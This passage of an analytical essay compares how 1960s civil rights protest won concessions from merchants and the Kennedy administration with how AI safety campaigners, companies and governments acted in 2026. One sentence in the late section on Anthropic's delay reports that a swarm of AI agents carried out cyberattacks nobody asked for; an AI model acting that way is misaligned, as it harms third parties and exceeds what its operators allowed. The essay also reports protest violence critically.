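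The study also shows a division of labor between militants and moderates. The size of the local NAACP branch had no effect on whether students held sit-ins, but cities with bigger branches were considerably more likely to have desegregated by the end of 1960. Established leaders of the NAACP and of civic and ministers' groups usually handled the negotiations, while students and militant adults mostly took no direct part. This is good evidence that moderates gained from disruption they had not started. It does not show that merchants preferred the NAACP because they feared something more radical, since they may simply have dealt with the people they already knew.

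### Kevin Young's argument and its critics

The historian Kevin Young, who worked on the study of southern antipoverty grants, argues that the whole movement won by hurting white business owners. In his account, boycotts forced executives to accept integration, and the executives then got politicians, judges and the police to accept it too. He thinks the usual story, in which televised brutality won over white Americans, exaggerates their sympathy. Three months after police used dogs against protesters in Birmingham, nearly two thirds of the public opposed the March on Washington.

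Some sociologists doubt that protest hurts its targets enough to matter. Biggs and Andrews cite Paul Burstein and Sarah Sausner, who argue that protest is too rare to affect policy and that parties and public opinion matter more. They also cite Edwin Amenta, who thinks mass disruption often backfires. These three sociologists wrote about policy in general, and before Young's article. The lunch counter study is evidence against their view for businesses, but it does not show that business losses changed federal law.

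In one of Young's own examples, heavy losses from a boycott were not enough to win the concession without a court ruling. The Montgomery bus boycott of 1955 and 1956 cost the bus service about $3,000 a day for nearly 13 months, or more than $1 million. It ended when the Supreme Court ruled against segregation on the buses.

Both sides quote Andrew Young, an aide to King. Kevin Young quotes him saying that the boycott and the demonstrations would have paralyzed Birmingham even without Connor and the dogs. Filvaroff and Wolfinger quote him explaining that the campaign used television to win over 40 percent of white people, who could form a majority with Black Americans. The two remarks are consistent if the boycott was meant to influence the merchants and the television pictures were meant to influence the rest of the country. Smyer had lost sales, but most of the senators Dirksen persuaded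 represented places without boycotts.

Young's argument is therefore convincing about the May 10 agreement, much less convincing about the Senate, and somewhere in between about Kennedy's decision to propose a bill. According to Arthur Schlesinger's memoir, which Young cites, Kennedy told Black leaders that the protests had made his administration act faster and were forcing Congress to consider legislation. Kennedy was referring to every kind of disruption, including marches and demonstrations that cost businesses little.

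The same memoir supports the radical flank claim more directly. Schlesinger wrote that Kennedy feared Black people might turn to "the mindless radicalism of the Negro militants" if the government did not deliver moderate reform. Schlesinger admired Kennedy, and the quoted words are his own interpretation of the president's reasoning. But the memoir came out in 1965, before Black Power, so the fears of 1966 could not have shaped it. The passage also fits Kennedy's own question about the Black Muslims on May 12. It makes it more credible that Kennedy feared militants, but does not show how much that fear added to his concern about demonstrations and the election.

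### The problem of going first

Smyer and his colleagues settled as a group, as business leaders did in many cities. In Austin, Texas, the managers of two national chains would not desegregate unless locally owned stores joined them, because they did not want to be singled out as "Yankee Merchants". Six stores in Nashville desegregated on the same day without telling the press beforehand, and nine in Durham, North Carolina, also acted together.

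In *Southern Business and Public Accommodations*, the economic historian Gavin Wright writes that most southern businesses resisted desegregation, even though it turned out to be very good for southern business. Owners believed that Black customers would drive away white ones with more money to spend. Only long and expensive sit-ins and boycotts persuaded national chains that a local agreement was the lesser evil. Most then found that white customers reacted less badly than they had feared. One manager said he would have supported desegregation from the start if he had "known it could have been done this easily."

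Some owners had good reason to worry. Cook and colleagues cite research on Washington, D.C., where cinemas lost profits after the authorities began to enforce a ban on segregation in 1953. The ban covered only the city, so perhaps white customers who objected went to segregated cinemas nearby. If so, the city's cinemas had the same problem as a store that desegregated alone.

Ordinary competition was unlikely to end businesses' refusal to serve Black customers. Cook and colleagues tested whether businesses in the *Green Book* became more common where the number of white customers fell. They used white deaths in the Second World War, which varied by county for reasons largely unrelated to local restaurants. Counties with 10 percent more white deaths had only about 0.65 percent more businesses that served Black customers. They write that, at that rate, it would have taken several world wars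 for even a quarter of businesses to serve everyone. Zahra and Beland (2024) reproduced the main result in *Replication Study of Cook et al (2023)*, but found that some related estimates were sensitive to the choice of statistical method.

A law that bound every business removed most of the danger of integrating first, because white customers could no longer take their money to a segregated rival. History News Network's review of Gavin Wright's *Sharing the Prize* says that civic leaders came to believe their businesses would be worse off if they integrated alone but better off if everyone did so together, and slowly began to call for a federal law they had once opposed. Wright describes a smaller change among many chains, which relaxed their opposition as local agreements spread. The government could therefore guarantee business owners that their competitors would have to integrate too,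 which the owners could not easily arrange themselves.

### The voluntary campaign of 1963

The Justice Department tried to get businesses to desegregate without such a law. On June 4, 1963, about 100 owners of hotels, restaurants and theaters met Kennedy and Johnson at the White House. Officials urged them and later groups to set up committees of Black and white residents, desegregate their businesses and use their influence on local newspapers and politicians. By the end of the year, the department estimated that 1,558 civic leaders, 23 governors and 134 business executives had taken part in such meetings. The president of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to its members in support of desegregation, and so did the National Restaurant Association.

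Officials gave three reasons for asking business owners to desegregate voluntarily while also proposing a law to compel them: Congress might not pass the bill, local progress would ease the pressure from street protests, and cities that went first would show others that desegregation could work. The voluntary campaign and the bill probably helped each other. An owner who thought a law was coming had less to lose by desegregating a few months early, since his rivals would soon have to follow.

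At the end of 1963, the department reported progress in 69 percent of southern cities, but some of those cities had not changed much. The department counted a city as desegregated if it had just one desegregated lunch counter or theater, so a city could qualify while most of its businesses still turned Black customers away. The campaign also did not cause all of the progress, since some cities had made changes before it began and others were responding to local protests that summer.

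After months of official persuasion and widespread protest, 31 percent of the cities had still made no progress, and officials recognized that persuasion was unlikely to work in the most resistant parts of the region. In Luders's terms, owners there probably still expected desegregation to cost them more than protest did. The Civil Rights Act changed that even for people who disliked it. In Fayetteville, North Carolina, the restaurant association had opposed the act but agreed to obey it once it passed, and several more local institutions then desegregated.

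## Comparing the 1960s government with AI companies and governments

People who fear that advanced AI could escape human control have begun marching, holding hunger strikes and blocking office doors. They want companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to slow down or stop building more capable systems, and they want governments to require it. Some expect confrontational protest to help the movement's moderates.

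In an interview for Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab said that disruptive protest can raise the profile of an issue so that "all boats rise", although violence can tarnish a whole movement. She gave the example of Insulate Britain, whose activists blocked major roads. In its research, Social Change Lab credits these unpopular protests with drawing attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups won changes in policy. Energy prices were also rising sharply in Britain, which gave ministers another reason to act. The article mentions the civil rights movement only as a precedent for courting arrest.

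Da Rui and Fournes, two campaigners at the protest group PauseAI, use the movement strategist Bill Moyer's four activist roles in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. Rebels force an issue onto the public agenda, reformers work inside institutions, organizers build mass support, and ordinary citizens make the concern respectable. Da Rui and Fournes think these roles reinforce one another. But they describe PauseAI as an organizer rather than a rebel, and they refuse to ally with groups they expect to encourage violence.

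In *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement* (September 2025), the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht accepted that activists can help moderates, but only if people see the two as clearly distinct and cannot link them. He thought this very unlikely for AI safety. He expected donors to connect the protesters with the policy organizations. Few people outside a small circle of experts know the policy organizations' work, so a protest may be the first thing a politician learns about AI safety. He also expected opponents to blame the whole field for any misstep.

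The history only partly supports Leicht's view. The Texas women's movement and the backlash against the Ford Foundation's grant in Cleveland both fit it. But in 1963 the administration backed a civil rights bill even though SNCC and the NAACP worked in the same coalition, so moderates did not need a clear separation from SNCC that year. The Nation of Islam, which had no part in the coalition, fits Leicht's condition much better.

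### The campaigners in 2026

PauseAI wants an international treaty to pause development of the most capable general-purpose AI. It has groups in more than 15 countries. Da Rui and Fournes report that it operated on less than $600,000 in its first three years. About 300 people came to its largest protest, in London. Its code of conduct requires members to obey the law.

The journalist Farahn Morgan (2026) writes in UnHerd that Stop AI's two founders met through PauseAI and started their own group because they wanted to use civil disobedience, which PauseAI did not allow. Stop AI seeks a permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses human abilities, and its members have blocked office entrances and chained doors shut. In November 2025 one founder, frustrated that the group was softening its message, struck its new leader during an argument over money. The group expelled him, a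 member warned the police that he might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. According to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*, the 20-year-old whom police arrested had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI forbids lawbreaking and immediately condemned the attack, but it still had to explain its connection to the suspect. Leicht had warned about this kind of association.

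Policy organizations such as ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) brief politicians and draft proposals, much as the NAACP's Washington office did. These organizations are not fully separate from the protesters; MIRI's president, Nate Soares, spoke at a protest outside Anthropic in March 2026. Other moderates have worked hard to keep their distance. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, parted with its director of public engagement a little over two weeks after hiring him, because of clips in which he talked about burning down AI laboratories. He said he regretted the language.

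PauseAI is more radical than ControlAI but more moderate than Stop AI, so its position is something like King's in 1963. However, the March on Washington was hundreds of times larger than PauseAI's biggest protest.

### Governments and voters

Elected governments can lose office over AI, as Kennedy could have over civil rights. Democrats won both the House and the Senate in the American midterm elections of November 3, 2026, according to *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026). President Donald Trump had dismissed calls to slow AI down.

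Opposition to AI data centers won votes in many places. Opponents of development won 40 of the 41 local ballot measures counted by Mills (2026) in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*. PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026) found that the Democrats who took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans had hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. Groups that favored faster AI development had raised large sums for the election, but Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, found that they struggled to turn the money into victories.

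At least one official, Republican governor Greg Abbott of Texas, gave ground before the election. He reversed his position during a tight race and urged state regulators to stop issuing new permits, according to Leubsdorf (2026) in *Trump's adamant AI stance*. A Democrat still won. Abbott's reversal meets the definition of a concession better than most events in the AI debate, because he changed his position when voters could punish him. But he was responding to anger about data centers, and a halt to permits in Texas is very different from a pause in AI development.

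AI itself mattered less to voters. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, told a Newsweek panel that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, at 1 percent. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) reported that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who lost had records of supporting AI. That is weak evidence that voters punished them for it, because Republicans were losing for many reasons. If Republicans who kept their seats in similar districts were just as friendly to AI, the losing members' support for it made no difference.

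*Trump's AI stance is politically toxic* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a September survey, taken before the election, in which 60 percent of the electorate wanted to slow AI development for safety's sake even if China got ahead. Yet AI ranked only 22nd among voters' concerns. Civil rights ranked far higher in mid-1963, but it had risen to that position in about six months, so AI's low ranking could also change quickly.

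Kennedy could also identify the voters who might make him lose Illinois. Worry about AI is spread across both parties and every state, so it is harder for politicians to calculate how many votes they would lose by not acting. But both parties can also compete for worried voters, as they competed for Black voters in 1960. Republicans in close races had begun to do so by September. Mike Rogers, a Senate candidate, said that "we must slow down development of AI."

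Da Rui and Fournes describe the same problem in Europe. At PauseAI's conference in Brussels in February, Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support.

The clearest federal example of public pressure came in 2025, when 99 senators voted to remove a ban on state AI laws from a bill. Leicht attributes the vote to the senators' belief that opposition to the ban was genuinely popular, and says that PauseAI contributed very little compared with the right-wing populist Steve Bannon. Voters may therefore be able to influence a government's AI policy without much help from AI safety protesters.

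### Investors, staff and rivals

AI companies depend on investors, employees and customers rather than voters. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, raising $81 billion. Eleven days later it announced that it had delayed training its next model. Its shares rose 15.9 percent that day, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). One day's price has many causes, but investors did not treat the delay as a disaster.

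Employees may have more influence than protesters do, because a company that depends on a few thousand specialists cannot easily ignore them. In July 2026, 1,386 people who worked at leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that progress could outrun people's ability to understand or control AI. They asked the US government, rather than their employers, to support an international effort to create the tools for slowing that progress, and they did not threaten to strike.

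Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, points out that candidates may exaggerate how much a practice mattered in order to seem a good fit. Amodei also has an interest in presenting Anthropic as the company that others copy. If his account is right, though, recruits are putting pressure on other companies through something close to a boycott, by withholding work those companies badly want.

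Competition pushes companies in the other direction, because a company that slows down alone could lose its lead. Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones.

### Who could order a slowdown

Kennedy and Congress together could pass a law that applied to restaurants in every state, and the law could work even if no other country desegregated. Nobody has comparable authority over AI. Anthropic can slow only its own AI development, and the United States cannot make Chinese companies slow down.

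But governments have a good deal of power at home. The technology commentator Michael Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, wrote that the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June 2026 and then restricted OpenAI's. If so, it could presumably impose a broader limit with the agreement of Congress and the president.

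Competition with the Soviet Union was a motive for federal civil rights concessions in the 1960s, whereas foreign competition now gives officials a reason not to check AI development. Trump told the public that whoever wins AI "wins", and PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reported that he did not want to give up the American lead over China.

How far the United States could slow down alone depends on what you think safety requires. Writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slowdown. That is far longer than the American lead, so he thinks it probably requires an agreement with China. Amodei also wants international coordination, but he believes companies and democratic governments can take useful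 steps first.

### A pause is hard to check

A Black customer could test whether a restaurant was obeying the Civil Rights Act by ordering lunch. It would be much harder to tell whether a company had paused AI development, because a pause could mean stopping the training of new models, stopping research, or not using new models to help build their successors. A company could do one of these without the others. Leading companies also do not accept the word "pause". Altman said that by "pacing" OpenAI meant going more slowly than it otherwise could, not stopping.

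After Anthropic announced its delay, a reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether the company had just finished one stage of work and moved its computers to another, which an outsider could not determine. To address this problem, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to giving outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, as some banks do with government supervisors, without waiting for its competitors.

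The right demand also changes as the technology does. Leicht points out that a movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would have an unworkable demand today. Road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits, but nobody can count the disasters that an AI law prevented. Da Rui and Fournes reply that a movement needs one clear demand to rally around, and that politicians who see an organized public will find other safety policies easier to support.

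The demand to desegregate lunch counters was unusually easy to check, even in the 1960s, compared with the movement's later demands for jobs and housing. Some of AI campaigners' demands are also easy to check. A government can publish a list of companies that have hired outside auditors, and anyone can see whether construction of a data center has started.

### What campaigners can withhold

Birmingham's Black residents could stop shopping downtown, and so many were willing to go to jail that the police ran out of room for them. AI protesters have little comparable leverage. Blocking one entrance to OpenAI's offices does not stop researchers from working, and the company does not depend on the protesters as customers. In September 2025, a founder of Stop AI who had already left the group fasted for 30 days outside Anthropic, and a filmmaker fasted for a shorter time outside Google DeepMind.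 Farahn Morgan reports that neither company responded.

A subscription boycott of AI companies is possible, but it would have to be enormous. The Birmingham merchants depended on Black customers who lived nearby, knew one another and met in the same churches. AI companies sell to people worldwide, and many of their customers are businesses with their own reasons to keep using the products.

AI safety groups do not control the most effective things to withhold from AI companies, which are researchers' labor and towns' permission for data centers. They therefore cannot offer to end either kind of resistance in return for a concession. PauseAI also does not speak for Stop AI, just as Wilkins did not speak for the young people of Birmingham, so protesters could still chain the door of a company that had settled with PauseAI.

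### Three decisions in late 2026

AI companies and the US government made some concessions in the autumn of 2026. The causes are harder to establish than in the 1960s because outsiders have no recordings of their private discussions like those Kennedy made, and a lack of evidence of fear doesn't prove there was none. The reasons they gave publicly and the order of events still allow a rough test.

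Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on November 30 that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision, and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard. His September essay had argued for slowing down because AI was speeding up its own development and because a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for. He did not name protest as a reason. He wrote that slowing AI had made little sense when people first proposed it in 2023, and in November he still called a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

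The employees are a more likely influence on Amodei than the protesters. The best evidence for the protesters' influence is that in March they asked chief executives to commit to a pause if everyone else did, and Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown six months later. But the employees' statement came out between those two events, and Amodei linked to it in September and used its title as his slogan. The protesters may have influenced the employees, but nothing in the public record shows it. A chief executive who had given in to protesters would also have little reason to admit it.

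The delay was small by campaigners' standards. The AI Futures Project estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because most research continues while pretraining waits, though Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates the effect. Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new leading model for research on more capable AI during its first 14 days. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, called this promise "so lame I can hardly find words for it". Lifland estimates that applying the 14-day rule throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the AI Futures Project's model and found that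 the rule would delay superintelligence, or AI far beyond human ability, by only 37 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model.

The antitrust suit of September 18 concerns an alleged concession by several companies at once. Amodei published his first essay on September 12, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed with him the same day. Four subscribers to AI services then sued, arguing that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of the plaintiffs' subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, Associated Press). The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself.

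The plaintiffs trace the alleged coordination to the employees' July statement and to the executives. Their lawsuit does not prove that the companies made an agreement, let alone that activists forced one, but it does show an obstacle to acting together. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety discussions. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Altman thought the companies could begin without a waiver, and the investor David Sacks, a Trump ally, told them to "go ahead and pace the frontier" without anyone's permission.

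In mid-September Trump blamed a "SICK conspiracy" for the warnings about AI, but on September 29 he and six companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a December Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the first deadlines. The companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027.

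Of the three decisions, the accord looks most like the concessions of 1963, because a president moved from dismissing a demand to accepting part of it within about two weeks. An election was five weeks away, and candidates in his party were breaking with him on AI. Days later, Gold (2026) wrote in *The AI industry balances Trump and a changing Washington* that the industry was preparing for a Democratic Congress. But the most visible demand came from the companies' own leaders, and there is no public evidence that Trump or his advisers were worried about PauseAI or Stop AI. The accord also resembles Kennedy's campaign of persuasion among southern business owners because it is voluntary. That campaign failed in the most resistant cities.

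### AI companies and the Birmingham merchants

AI companies do not stand for election, so they have more in common with Birmingham's merchants than with the president. Like the merchants, they risk losing ground to competitors if they act first. A company three months ahead of its nearest rival would lose half its lead if it alone delayed all its work by six weeks, but would keep its lead if both companies did. Many merchants eventually preferred a law that bound their competitors too, and AI executives were asking for one in September 2026.

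The merchants could solve part of the problem by desegregating together, because their important rivals were a few streets away. AI companies have rivals in China, and if American companies agree to slow down, they may have to defend the agreement in court.

The larger difference is that the merchants faced what Luders calls a high disruption cost, whereas AI protesters have so far imposed almost none. The concession cost could also be much higher for AI companies, since a long pause might let a competitor take the market. Sidney Smyer could remain a segregationist and still decide that settling was good business, but an AI executive who does not share the campaigners' fears has no comparable reason to settle.

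Many merchants overestimated the cost of desegregating, and the rise in Anthropic's share price is weak evidence that AI executives may also overestimate the cost of moderate steps. That rise is not much evidence about the cost of a real pause.

### Firm differences and differences of degree

| | Presidency, 1963 | Merchants, 1963 | AI companies, 2026 | US government, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
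| Can voters remove it? | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Can it bind its rivals? | Yes, at home, with Congress | Only by local agreement | No, and agreements carry legal risk | Yes, at home; not in China |
| Can outsiders check a concession? | Yes, by ordering a meal | Yes, by ordering a meal | Only with inside access | Easily for audits or permits, less so for a pause |
| What can people withhold? | Votes and calm in the streets | Custom | Skilled work, and perhaps custom | Votes and local permission for data centers |

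AI companies and the governments that regulate them clearly differ from the 1960s federal government in two ways. Voters don't elect the heads of AI companies, so the electoral pressure that Kennedy felt can reach a company only through a government. No government can bind every AI developer in the world, whereas Congress could bind the restaurants it wanted to desegregate. An international treaty could narrow the second difference, but countries could refuse to join it, an option southern restaurant owners didn't have under federal law.

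The other differences are matters of degree. Voters cared far less about AI in 2026 than about civil rights in mid-1963, but a serious accident could change that quickly. Verification is poor but could improve if outside evaluators gain real access. Congress could grant the antitrust waiver that Hawley refused. The AI protest groups are tiny. SNCC was small too, but many people who never joined it were willing to march in the towns where it worked.

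A group's ability to act as a bargaining partner is also a matter of degree. King could not fully control the streets of Birmingham, but he could end a boycott. AI safety groups would have similar bargaining power only if they organized many of the researchers, customers or voters who already have some power over AI companies and governments.
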